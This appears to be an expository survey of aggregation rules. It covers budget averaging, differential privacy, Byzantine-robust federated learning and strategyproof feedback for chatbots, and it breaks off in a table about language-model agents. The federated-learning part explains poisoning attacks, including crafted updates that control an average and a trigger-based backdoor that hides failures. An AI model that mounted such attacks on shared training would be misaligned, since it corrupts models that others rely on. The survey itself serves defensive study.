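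These mechanisms can be proportional up to rounding when every resident wants only one item, but some results will still look strange. For example, when two residents propose (4, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0), one mechanism returns (2, 1, 1), giving a unit to the third item, which neither resident wanted.

Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that if residents may propose fractions but the result must be in whole units, any strategyproof rule that can produce every possible division is a dictatorship. A designer whose budget can only be divided into whole units should therefore ask for proposals in whole units, even though this prevents some residents from stating exactly what they want.

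### Other rules and other preferences

With two items, moving-phantom mechanisms are the only strategyproof rules that are anonymous, continuous and treat all items alike. Researchers didn't know for several years whether this was also true with more items, until *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) showed that other such rules exist. The paper also proved that the lower bounds on how far moving-phantom mechanisms can be from the mean apply to these rules. Cembrano and colleagues add that none of the new rules is proportional, so a designer can ignore them for now.

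The assumption about preferences matters much more than the choice of mechanism. Zhou proved that if residents may have any convex quadratic preferences, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship unless its possible results all lie along a line. Moving-phantom mechanisms are not strategyproof when residents can have preferences such as wanting a new library only if the town also builds a road to it.

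Some other preferences make the problem easier. Brandt and co-authors consider residents who judge a budget by its worst-funded item, relative to what they proposed for it. A resident who asked for 0.6 for parks and 0.4 for roads would rate (0.3, 0.7) at one half, because parks received half the requested amount. For such residents, a rule can be strategyproof, proportional and Pareto efficient all at once. This assumption about preferences might suit a project that needs all its parts in fixed proportions, but probably not a town choosing between unrelated services.

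### The case for averaging the proposals

Elkind and colleagues compare the mean with seven other rules, including rescaled medians, the Utilitarian rule and Independent Markets. They conclude that the mean is easy to explain and does better on fairness than any of the others. The mean is proportional, and when all residents propose the same share for an item, it gives the item that share. Independent Markets may not, since it gave parks 0.6 when both residents proposed 0.8. Elkind and colleagues warn that such a result could cause dissatisfaction if the town publishes the proposals.

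Under the mean, an item's share also depends only on what residents propose for that item, which isn't true under moving phantoms. When resident A lied to get more money for parks, A's proposal for libraries fell from 0.1 to 0 and nobody else's changed, but the share for libraries rose from 0.35 to 0.40.

Elkind and colleagues prove that with three or more items, the mean is the only anonymous rule with both of these properties. We can see roughly why if one resident moves 0.05 from roads to parks. No proposal for libraries has changed, so libraries must get the same amount as before, and parks must gain exactly what roads lose. This must hold whatever the other residents propose, which is possible only if the result always changes by the same fraction of any change in a proposal.

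The mean isn't strategyproof, and it isn't always Pareto efficient either. Elkind and colleagues argue that strategyproofness matters less at a large conference, where attendees can't easily predict one another's preferences, than in a family or a small organisation. But a resident can gain from lying with just a good guess about which items will get more than the resident wants. In the town's example, A, acting alone, could bring the result 0.07 closer to A's true preference by moving 0.1 from libraries to parks in A's report. B and C could each gain as much by moving 0.1 away from an item that gets more than they want.

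If all three lie in this way, the result is about (0.42, 0.20, 0.38). This is an equilibrium, and it is closer to the honest mean than the Independent Markets result is. But averaging has other equilibria here, including one that gives (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so the town can't be sure which result it will get.

The effect is larger in the example where one resident proposes (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0, 1). If both report honestly, the mean gives parks 0.25. If the first resident reports (1, 0) instead, parks get 0.5, which is what that resident wants. The second resident has already put everything on roads, so they can't change their report to bring the parks share back down.

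## Using differential privacy to weaken the incentive to lie in large groups

In a town of thousands, one resident's proposal hardly changes the average, and the town can add random noise so that each proposal matters even less. *Differential privacy* is a limit on how much one person's report can change the probability of any result. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose data go into published statistics. If one person's report barely affects the results, they reveal little about that person. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar pointed out that the person also has little to gain by lying.

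Suppose x and x′ are two lists of reports that differ in only one person's report. A rule is ε-differentially private if, for all such lists and any set S of results:

probability of a result in S under x ≤ e^ε × probability of a result in S under x′

The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means a stricter limit. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so nobody can raise the probability of any event by more than about 10.5 per cent of its original value by changing their report. A probability of 40 per cent would stay between about 36 and 44 per cent.

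### Why a lie gains little

Suppose a sender's satisfaction with each result is a number from 0 to 1. Their expected satisfaction is the sum, over all results, of the result's probability times their satisfaction with it. A lie can multiply each probability by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the whole sum by at most e^ε:

expected satisfaction after lying ≤ e^ε × expected satisfaction after telling the truth

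Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, shows that under differential privacy a lie can raise a person's expected satisfaction by at most ε, a property called *approximate truthfulness*. For example, if the truth gives 0.50 and ε is 0.1, no lie can give more than about 0.55. Roth warns that the argument fails if satisfaction can be negative, because a lie could then raise an expected value of zero to a positive one, which is more than any multiple of zero.

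The argument doesn't assume single-peaked preferences. It therefore covers residents who prefer either extreme to a compromise, for whom the median gives no guarantee.

If a coalition of k senders changes its reports one at a time, each change multiplies the expected satisfaction by at most e^ε, so all k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). Avigad (2008), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, notes that this limit applies to the members' total satisfaction, so they can't get around it by paying each other, whereas under the median two residents could gain by bribing a third.

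The limit weakens quickly as coalitions grow. With ε at 0.1, ten members acting together could multiply their total satisfaction by up to 2.7. Repeated use also weakens the limit, because the values of ε add up. A benchmark published daily with ε at 0.1 reaches a total ε of 1 after ten days.

### The private mean

A designer can compute a differentially private mean of n reports in three steps:

1. Choose a range before seeing the reports, and move any report outside it to the nearest limit.
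2. Average the reports.
3. Add a random number from a Laplace distribution (the double exponential distribution mentioned earlier) with this scale:

scale = (width of the range) / (nε)

The density of a Laplace distribution at distance d from its centre is proportional to e^(−d/scale). One report can move the average by at most the width of the range divided by n. Moving the centre by that much changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

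The table shows the noise for reports between 0 and 1 when ε is 0.1:

| Senders | Scale of the noise | Chance that the noise exceeds 0.1 in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | Practically zero |

With 1,000 senders, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.014, which is acceptable for many purposes. With 20 senders, it is 0.71, so the committee would do better to ignore the reports and always choose 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. To reduce the noise's scale to 0.01, a committee of 20 would have to raise ε to 5. A single member could then make some results up to 148 times as likely by changing their report, so the limit on each member's influence would do little to discourage lying.

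### Exaggeration remains the best reply

The noise in the private mean is symmetric and doesn't depend on the reports. A resident who wants a higher result therefore still does best to report the top of the scale, as under the plain mean.

Suppose 700 residents want a parkland share of 0.7 and 300 want none. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 0.49. If one of the 700 reports 1 instead of 0.7, the mean rises by only 0.0003, but if all 700 do so, it rises by 0.21 to 0.7. This is an equilibrium, because the 700 now have the result they want and the other 300 can't report less than 0. Adding noise with a scale of 0.01 doesn't change anyone's choice. The damage can be worse when senders have evidence instead of wishes, because reports in large averaging games can lose nearly all their information.

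Each resident can change the plain mean of 1,000 reports between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001. A resident who cares only about the distance between the result and their peak therefore gains at most 0.001 by lying, even without noise.

The noise matters more when a small change in the result has large consequences. Suppose a contractor gets a job only if the average parkland share is at least 0.5, and that lying would move the average from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Without noise, the contractor can secure the job by lying, but noise of scale 0.01 means that lying raises the chance of getting it only from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent.

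### The indifference objection

Differential privacy also limits how much a sender can lose by lying. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) proves that when ε is below 1, a sender's expected satisfaction differs by less than 2ε between any two reports. Senders are therefore nearly indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

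Under some private rules, lying is even the best choice whatever the others do. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a seller whose digital product costs nothing to copy. Each buyer values it at slightly more than 0.5 or slightly more than 1, and the seller must set a price of 0.5 or 1. The seller uses the *exponential mechanism*, a private rule that McSherry and Talwar introduced. It gives each option a score and chooses at random, with these probabilities:

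probability of an option ∝ e^(ε × score / (2 × sensitivity))

The sensitivity is the most that one report can change any option's score. Here the score is the seller's total revenue according to the reports. A buyer who reports the lower value makes the lower price more likely and can still buy at either price, so every buyer does best to report the lower value. If there are 1,000 buyers who would all pay 1, the seller almost certainly charges 0.5 and earns half the possible revenue.

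Roth's partial answer is to let part of the outcome depend directly on the sender's own report. In Roth's version of the sale, the seller refuses anyone whose reported value is below the price, so a buyer who understates their value may miss a purchase they wanted. Truthful reporting is still only approximately optimal, but some lies now clearly hurt the person who tells them.

### Restoring a strict incentive

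Nissim and colleagues make truthful reporting strictly better than lying by choosing at random between a differentially private rule and one that punishes lies.

Suppose a health authority will build two clinics along a road of length 1 and wants to minimise the average distance that residents travel. Each resident lives at one of 11 evenly spaced sites and reports which one. The authority usually chooses two of these sites with the exponential mechanism and lets residents use whichever clinic they like. But with a small probability q, it chooses two neighbouring sites at random, without using the reports, and makes each resident use the clinic nearest to their reported home. A resident who lied may then have to use the farther clinic.

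Truthful reporting is strictly best if:

q × p × γ ≥ 2ε

On the left side, γ is the least that a liar loses when the random choice exposes the lie, and p is the probability of the least likely choice that exposes a lie. The right side is the limit on what a lie can gain under the private rule. In the clinic example, a liar who must use the wrong clinic travels 0.1 farther, so γ is 0.1. Each of the ten neighbouring pairs has a probability of 0.1, and every possible lie is exposed by at least one pair, so p is also 0.1. Therefore, q must be at least 200ε.

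The authority therefore needs a very small ε, which requires a very large population. For a million residents, Nissim and colleagues' formulas set ε at about 0.0004 and q at about 0.07. With these values, the expected average distance exceeds the smallest possible one by at most 0.22 of the road's length. For 100 million residents, the limit falls to about 0.025. These are worst-case limits, so the typical error may be much smaller. As the population n grows, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n).

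The method has three requirements:

- No single report may change any option's score by much.
- The number of options must not grow too fast as the population grows.
- Senders must do something after the decision that the designer can restrict, such as using a clinic or buying a product. For any two types of sender, at least one possible decision must lead them to act differently.

The last requirement rules out the park example. Once the town has chosen a parkland share, residents have nothing left to choose, so the town can't hold them to what they reported. A single clinic has the same problem, because everyone has to use it.

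The town could instead adopt a randomly chosen resident's report with probability q and use the mean otherwise, which also gives residents a reason to tell the truth. If a resident who cares about distance shifts their report by d, they gain at most (1 − q)d/n through the mean and lose qd/n through the random choice. Truthful reporting is therefore guaranteed to be best only if q is at least one half, however large the town is, and few towns would let one random resident decide that often.

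Punishment isn't enough without the private rule, because a lie may still be worthwhile if the liar gains a lot from it. Nissim and colleagues describe a sale in which a single buyer who admits to a high value raises the price from almost nothing to 1. Every buyer then prefers to report a low value, even at the risk of having to act on it.

When senders' preferences depend on one another's information, the lottery still makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, but telling the truth may not be a sender's best choice if others lie. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) instead adds payments to the exponential mechanism so that senders report truthfully. Charging senders is practical in an auction but probably not in a committee.

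### Private medians

The median is already strategyproof under single-peaked preferences, but a designer who uses it may also want to protect the senders' privacy.

Adding Laplace noise to the median doesn't work well. If 501 residents report 0 and 500 report 1, changing one report can move the median from 0 to 1. The noise must be large enough to cover this worst case, so its scale is 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1, however many people report.

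The exponential mechanism works better. The designer can score each possible result by its total distance to the reports, with smaller distances scoring higher. For 1,000 peaks spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the result typically differs from the true median by about 0.1. Scoring results by how evenly they divide the reports reduces this to about 0.03, which is still twice the noise in the private mean.

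Randomising the median in this way also means that people can sometimes gain by lying, which is impossible under the plain median. Suppose nine residents want 0, a tenth wants 0.5, and the possible results are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With distance scores and ε at 1, the tenth resident's expected distance from the result is 0.3910 after a truthful report and 0.3902 after a report of 0.75, so lying brings a tiny gain.

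### Related ideas for large populations

Economists have also studied rules that become harder to manipulate as the population grows. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a criterion for markets in which participants take prices as given. Once the market is large enough, truthful reporting must be approximately optimal for a sender given the likely behaviour of others, whereas ordinary strategyproofness requires it to be optimal against every possible set of reports.

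The criterion is more useful for markets than for averaging. A bidder who takes the price as given still has a reason to report their true value, because the report determines whether they buy. But if residents take the average as given, they have no reason to report truthfully, because every report leads to the same result.

In *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012) study a coordinator who recommends an action to each player but can't enforce it. Even if players have little direct effect on one another, one player may greatly affect the recommendations. In their example, a coordinator sends everyone to either the beach or the mountains, depending on which type of holidaymaker is in the majority. If the numbers are close, one person can change the whole group's destination by withdrawing.

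Their solution is *joint differential privacy*, which limits how much a player's information can affect the recommendations to other players, but not the recommendation to that player. If the coordinator recommends an approximate equilibrium, players gain almost nothing by opting out or ignoring the advice. But Kearns and colleagues assume that participants report truthfully, or that the coordinator can check their reports and punish lies.

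*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) uses joint differential privacy to limit what agents gain by sharing false information while they solve a problem together. It rejects ordinary differential privacy as too strict, because agents have no incentive to report truthfully if their information barely affects any of the results, including their own. Joint differential privacy has no such advantage for a published average, because everyone receives the same result.

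Other work uses rewards instead of privacy when senders hold data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes rewards based on the quality of the dataset each agent submits. In *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), contributors decide how much costly data to collect. The paper proves that if every contributor has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, nobody collects any data. It therefore looks for rules under which honesty is an equilibrium.

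### When the method is suitable

Near-indifference is enough if lying has a cost of its own, such as effort, guilt or the risk of getting caught. A private rule limits the gain from a lie to ε times the sender's *stake*, meaning the difference in value between their best and worst results. A sender will be honest if lying costs more than that. Nissim and colleagues object that McSherry and Talwar give no clear way to set ε, but a designer who can estimate the cost of lying can use it to choose a value. For reports between 0 and 1, the number of senders needed is then:

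n = 1 / (ε × acceptable scale of the noise)

Suppose a company surveys its employees to decide whether to keep its canteen contractor, and the decision is worth $20 to each of them. If ε is 0.01, no employee can gain more than 20 cents by lying, and most people would probably not bother. The company needs 10,000 responses to keep the noise to a scale of 0.01.

If the employees cared only about how far the average score was from their own, the company could use a plain mean on a bounded scale and get a similar limit on the incentive to lie without adding noise. The noise is useful here because the contract depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

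The method is unsuitable for a small panel with large stakes. If a bank stands to gain $10 million when a benchmark passes a certain level, an ε of 0.1 still lets it gain up to $1 million by lying. Reducing that to $1,000 requires an ε of 0.0001, and keeping the noise to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 would then require a million banks.

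## Aggregating updates from many machines in distributed learning

Training a machine-learning model can take so much computation or data that engineers spread the work over many machines. The model is a list of numbers called *parameters*, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. Each machine, or *worker*, holds some of the examples. A central server then repeats three steps:

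1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker uses its own examples to compute a *gradient*, which shows how fast the error rises as each parameter increases.
3. The server combines the gradients into one vector and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

In *federated learning*, the workers are phones, hospitals or companies that keep their data private. Each worker usually trains for several steps on its own, then sends the server the total change in the parameters, called an *update*. An update is a report with one dimension for each model parameter, so it can have a few dozen dimensions or many billions. The server can't see the data behind an update, so it can't check the update directly. Most servers average the updates, often giving more weight to workers with more data.

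### Why one faulty worker can control an average

In 2017 Peva Blanchard and co-authors showed that a single faulty worker can make the average update equal any vector. If there are n workers, the faulty one sends n times the target vector, minus the sum of the other updates. Giving that worker a smaller weight doesn't help, because it can send a larger vector.

Suppose four honest workers send updates for a model with two parameters: A sends (1, 3), B sends (2, 2), C sends (2, 4) and D sends (3, −1). Their mean is (2, 2). If a faulty worker E sends (−18, −18), the mean of all five is (−2, −2), so the model moves in exactly the wrong direction. The robust rules give these results:

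| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | (−2, −2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (1.67, 1.33) |
| Krum, set to withstand one faulty worker | (1, 3) |
| Geometric median | (1.91, 2.01) |

### Robust rules as algorithms

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the b smallest and b largest values and averages the rest. For the first parameter in the example, it drops −18 and 3 and averages 1, 2 and 2.

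Krum, which Blanchard and co-authors proposed, selects one worker's whole update. The designer chooses f, the number of faulty workers to withstand, and the server then does the following:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. Give each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest score.

In the example, each score covers two neighbours. A scores 4, B and C score 6, D scores 30 and E scores 1,530, so Krum returns A's update. Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which means each score covers at least f + 1 neighbours. At most f − 1 of a faulty worker's neighbours can also be faulty, so at least two are honest. A faulty worker can therefore get a low score only if its update is close to honest updates.

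The geometric median has no simple formula, but a server can find it with Weiszfeld's method. The server starts from the mean, weights each update by one divided by its distance from the current point, moves to the weighted average, and repeats the last two steps. In the example, the point moves from (−2, −2) to (0.82, 0.59), then to (1.51, 1.45), and settles at about (1.91, 2.01). E is so far away that it gets little weight.

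| Rule | Faulty workers tolerated among n | Work per round for d parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than n/2 | nd log n |
| Trimmed mean | Up to b | nd log n |
| Krum | Up to (n − 3)/2 | n²d |
| Geometric median | Fewer than n/2 | nd for each reweighting |

### How much error remains

A robust rule limits the damage from faulty workers but doesn't remove it. Dong Yin and co-authors calculated in 2018 how much remains when honest workers draw their examples from the same distribution. For n workers with r examples each, of whom a share α are faulty, the error of the trained model is at most of this order:

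α/√r + 1/√(nr)

The term 1/√(nr) is the error that would remain if every worker were honest, because nr is the total number of examples. The term α/√r is the error that faulty workers can add. An honest gradient computed from r examples differs from the true one by about 1/√r, so a faulty worker can report a gradient that is wrong by about that much without standing out. With 100 workers, 10,000 examples each and ten faulty workers, both terms are 0.001. Adding workers reduces only the first term, so beyond some point giving each worker more data is better.

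Yin and co-authors also proved that no method can improve on this order. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra term of 1/r, because the median of skewed noise differs from its mean. This term exceeds 1/√(nr) when there are more workers than examples per worker.

For the trimmed mean, the share of values trimmed at each end replaces α in the bound, and it must be at least as large as α. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, point out that designers usually don't know α. The guarantee fails if they trim too little, and they lose accuracy unnecessarily if they trim too much.

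Wang and colleagues also improve the error bounds for models in which only s of the d features matter. Earlier bounds grew with √d, while theirs grow with √(s log d). With 20 relevant features out of 10,000, these factors are 100 and about 14.

### Honest workers with different data

The bounds above assume that honest workers have similar data, which is rarely true of hospitals or phones. Suppose seven of ten workers report values near 0 for some parameter and three report values near 1. The right answer is 0 if the three are faulty, but 0.3 if they are honest hospitals with different patients. The reports are identical in both cases, so every rule must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

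More training doesn't solve this problem. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) uses G² for the average squared difference between the honest workers' gradients and their mean, though its definition also allows for differences that grow with the gradient itself. In the worst case, the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order (f/n) × G², however long training lasts. A squared gradient of zero would mean the server had found parameters that no small step could improve.

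One remedy is to average the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. But one faulty worker spoils its whole group's average, so withstanding f faulty workers requires more than 2f groups. Four hospitals in groups of two form only two groups, too few to withstand even one faulty member.

### Which hospitals bear the cost

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compared eight rules in 54,214 training runs on medical data. Four hospitals held data on heart disease, six regions data on breast cancer survival, and six centres images of skin lesions. The table shows overall scores out of 100 when every participant was honest and had equal weight, but the server still defended against one faulty participant.

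| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | Too few hospitals | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Centred clipping measures how far each update is from a reference point, shortens any difference longer than a set limit, and then averages the differences. It barely worsened the results here, probably because it uses every hospital's update, whereas Krum uses only one. In the breast cancer data, Krum chose the smallest region, with 40 patients, more than four times as often as it would have if it had chosen all regions equally often.

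The median and geometric median gave less influence to participants whose updates were far from the others, and these participants weren't always the small ones. In the heart disease model, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients had about half of an equal share of influence under the median. In the skin lesion model, the largest centre had about half of an equal share. The smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients rose from 77 per cent under the mean to 91 per cent under the geometric median.

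Weighting hospitals by their number of patients creates a different problem. The largest skin centre held 53.4 per cent of the training images, so the weighted median returned that centre's update. The other five centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving. When the largest centre was faulty, its attacks caused a loss of 25.1 points under the weighted median and 3.8 under the unweighted one. Malkani recommends counting each hospital once when identifying suspicious updates to remove, then weighting only the updates that remain.

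These figures exclude the accuracy lost by going without the centre's honest data, which can be larger than the damage from an attack. Malkani measured this loss by also training each model without the faulty hospital. When a Cleveland hospital with 41 per cent of the heart patients was faulty, the median's accuracy fell by about 19 points, but it fell just as far when Cleveland was absent. The median had blocked the attack, although the total fall alone would suggest that it had failed.

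A subtler attack did cause harm. The faulty hospital sent values one standard deviation from the honest average, close enough to look normal. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and only 0.3 under the plain mean. A robust rule therefore has to withstand plausible errors as well as absurd ones, and the median can do worse than the mean against plausible ones.

The study is a single-author preprint. It uses simple linear models, so its figures may not carry over to large neural networks. It also assumes that hospitals report their size truthfully, but if weights depend on size, a hospital could gain influence by overstating it.

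### Two faulty clients out of four

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), Mitra, Nipu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how many flights a jet engine has left before it fails. Four clients each held simulated data on 50 engines. In the hardest test, two clients multiplied their updates by −10. The table shows the typical prediction error in flight cycles, averaged over five runs.

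| Rule | All four honest | Two of four faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.6 | 84.0 |
| Trimmed mean or median | 16.7 | 84.0 |
| Krum | 18.7 | 24.0 |

With four clients, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule, because both drop the highest and lowest values and average the other two. This rule fails when two faulty values are both above or both below the correct ones, because it drops only one of them and includes the other in the average.

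Krum succeeded, but its guarantee doesn't cover even one faulty client among four, and its error varied widely between runs. With n = 4 and f = 1, each update's score depends only on the distance to its nearest neighbour, so Krum picks one of the two updates that are closest together. The faulty clients each multiplied their own update by −10, which also made the distance between them ten times as large, so the honest pair was closer. If the faulty clients had sent identical updates, that distance would have been zero and Krum would have chosen one of those updates.

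Mitra and colleagues repeated the test with six clients, two of them faulty. The trimmed mean still had an error of 84.0, because it dropped only one value at each end. The median's error was 37.3 and Krum's was about 21. When the designer sets f to 2, each Krum score covers two neighbours, so two identical faulty updates far from the rest would no longer get the lowest score.

Prediction error doesn't reveal every attack. In another test, one faulty client trained the model to miss imminent failures whenever a sensor showed a particular reading. Under the mean, the error on ordinary data was 16.9, almost the same as without the attack, but the model missed 95 per cent of imminent failures with that reading. The median reduced this to 50 per cent and Krum to 6 per cent. A designer therefore has to test directly for missed failures like these.

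Honest differences between clients may call for sharing less of the model instead. When each client shared all but the final layers, the error was 15.0, compared with 13.8 for training on all the data in one place and 17.9 for training separately. But sharing less didn't protect against the hidden attack unless Mitra and colleagues combined it with Krum.

### Training without a server

A central server is a single point of failure. In a network without one, each client sends its gradient to all the others and combines what it receives. Faulty clients can cause honest ones to receive different sets of gradients, which makes the honest clients' models increasingly different from one another.

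Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, propose a way for clients to settle on nearly the same geometric median. Each client repeats these steps several times:

1. For each parameter, discard as many values at each end as could be faulty, which leaves a trusted range.
2. Compute the geometric median of every group of n − f gradients, and find the smallest range for each parameter that contains all these medians.
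3. Take the midpoint of the overlap between the two ranges, and send it to the other clients as the new vector.

Cambus and colleagues prove that the clients' vectors converge, and that the result is within a factor of 2√d of the best approximation to the honest clients' geometric median that any method could guarantee, where d is the number of parameters. This guarantee is weak for large models, since the factor is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters. They also show that Krum has no such guarantee.

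In experiments with ten clients, one of them faulty, the method was over 78 per cent accurate in every setting, even though the clients had different kinds of data. It had to consider only ten groups of nine clients. With 30 clients, nine of them possibly faulty, there would be about 14 million groups, so the method as described suits small networks.

### Clients that come and go

Phones and satellites are often offline, so each round of training involves only some of the clients. A robust rule works on the clients present in that round, and by chance they may include too many faulty ones. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the formula for this risk. If k of N clients take part and F of the N are faulty, the probability that exactly i of the participants are faulty is:

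C(F, i) × C(N − F, k − i) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are faulty, and the rule fails if at least half the participants are. The risk depends strongly on how many take part:

| Participants per round | Risk in one round | Risk of at least one such round in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 30 | Less than 0.001% | 0.04% |

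The last column assumes that rounds are independent, which may not hold for satellites on fixed orbits. One bad round doesn't necessarily ruin the model, since later rounds may repair it.

Faulty clients can also choose when to take part. If the 20 faulty clients are always available and the 80 honest ones are available a quarter of the time, about half the participants in a typical round are faulty. Maric and Abbas suggest that the server wait when too few clients are present, and limit the influence of clients that take part unusually often. Waiting helps in this example if the server counts each client only once, because every client that joins later is honest. Once 60 clients have taken part, only a third are faulty.

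### Adding privacy for each participant

The final model can reveal information about its training data, so a designer may want differential privacy as well as robustness. *User-level* privacy protects everything a client contributes, rather than a single record. The server adds enough noise to the combined update to hide the effect of any one honest client.

Xiang and colleagues recommend the trimmed mean for this purpose, because one client's effect on it shrinks as the number of clients grows. If a quarter of the clients may be faulty, their formula requires about 2.2 times as much noise as for a plain mean with no faulty clients. They also prove that the squared gradient at the final model is, in the worst case, at least of this order:

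(f/n) × G² + (1 + f/n) × d × G² × log(1/δ) / (ε² × (n − f)²)

The term (f/n) × G² comes from differences among honest clients, as before, and the rest comes from the privacy protection. δ is the small probability with which the privacy limit is allowed to fail. The privacy term grows with the number of parameters, d, but falls with the square of the number of honest clients. If the number of clients doubles and the share of faulty ones stays the same, the privacy term falls to a quarter and the (f/n) × G² term doesn't change.

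The experiments used 1,000 clients, of whom 250 were faulty, to train models that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Each client held images of only two of the ten kinds. When noise was added for privacy, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate rule under attack. Centred clipping also reached a useful accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median did not.

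### Faulty workers and strategic ones

*Byzantine resilience*, the property that the rules in this section provide, differs from strategyproofness:

| | Byzantine resilience | Strategyproofness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may misreport? | A minority | Everyone |
| What do they want? | Anything, including pure damage | A result close to their own peak |
| What does the rule guarantee? | Limited damage | No gain from lying |

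El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to expect every participant to pull the result towards their own goal, as when companies, activists and politicians all try to influence what a platform recommends. Resilience alone doesn't give such participants a reason to be honest. The geometric median, for example, withstands any minority but isn't strategyproof.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for people who care about distance from a known peak, but this guarantee doesn't extend to training a shared model. A hospital wants a model that works well for its own patients and usually doesn't know which parameters would achieve that. The guarantee also assumes that the best value of one parameter doesn't depend on the others, which is false in training. And a hospital can misreport in one round to influence the next.

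### Competitors who train together

Companies that train a model together may compete for the same customers. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023), by Dorner and co-authors, models firms that want their own model to be accurate and their rivals' to be inaccurate. In the simplest version, each firm sends an estimate of an unknown mean and the server returns the average. A firm can add random noise to its message and later subtract that noise from the average, so the noise harms only its rivals. Every firm then gains by adding more noise, which makes the average useless.

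Robust rules treat such a firm as an attacker to be filtered out. Dorner and co-authors instead charge each firm for sending a message far from the average, which gives it this reward:

reward = rivals' average squared error − λ × own squared error − C × (distance between own message and the average)²

The weight λ is how much the firm cares about its own accuracy. To find how large the penalty C must be, suppose one of five firms adds noise with a variance of 100. The noise has a weight of one fifth in the average, so each rival's squared error rises by 100/25, or 4. The firm's message moves away from the average by four fifths of the noise, so its penalty rises by 64C. The firm therefore gains nothing by adding noise if C is at least 1/16. For n honest firms with the same choice, the threshold is 1/(n − 1)², so a small penalty is enough in a large group.

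The paper also covers training over many rounds, for models whose error has a single lowest point. It finds that suitable penalties make honesty worthwhile and give results comparable to full cooperation. But when firms have different data, a firm with unusual customers pays a larger penalty even if it is honest, and it could pay less by sending an update closer to what it expects from the others.

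### Learning from people's preferences

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a program estimates from their choices how much they value different features of an answer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly by those estimates. People who want to steer the chatbot may lie about which answers they prefer.

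*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Buening and co-authors, proposes a median rule for this setting. The program estimates each person's weights on the features separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then trains the chatbot to maximise a cautious version of the resulting score, which allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Because the rule uses medians, nobody can reverse the sign of a median weight in their own favour by misreporting. For example, if someone values humour positively but the median weight on humour is negative, that person can't raise the median by misreporting.

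This makes honesty optimal if the chatbot can have more or less of each feature independently, because then only the signs matter. Honesty may not be optimal if features compete. Suppose a chatbot must divide its effort between detail and warmth in proportion to the median weights. Two people give detail weights of 1 and 5, and both give warmth a weight of 1. A third person's true weights are 4 and 4, so they want equal effort on both. If they report honestly, the medians are 4 for detail and 1 for warmth. If they instead report a weight of 1 for detail, both medians are 1 and the chatbot divides its effort equally, as they want.

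The paper proves that any strategyproof method, meaning one that makes honesty optimal, performs k times worse in the worst case than the best policy for a group of k people. A group of ten could therefore get a tenth of the total benefit available. Under assumptions about how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the median rule is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

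## Aggregating numerical judgments from language-model agents

The senders can also be language models. Developers ask several of them to score an answer, estimate a quantity or give the probability of an event, and then combine the numbers. Each *agent* is a language model with its own instructions, so one model can supply any number of agents. Unlike a committee of people, a panel of agents can answer thousands of test questions before deployment, so the designer can measure its errors.

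### Finding out why the numbers are wrong

The best rule depends on where the errors come from. Questions with known answers help to tell the possible sources apart:

| Source of error | What test questions show | What helps |
|---|---|---|
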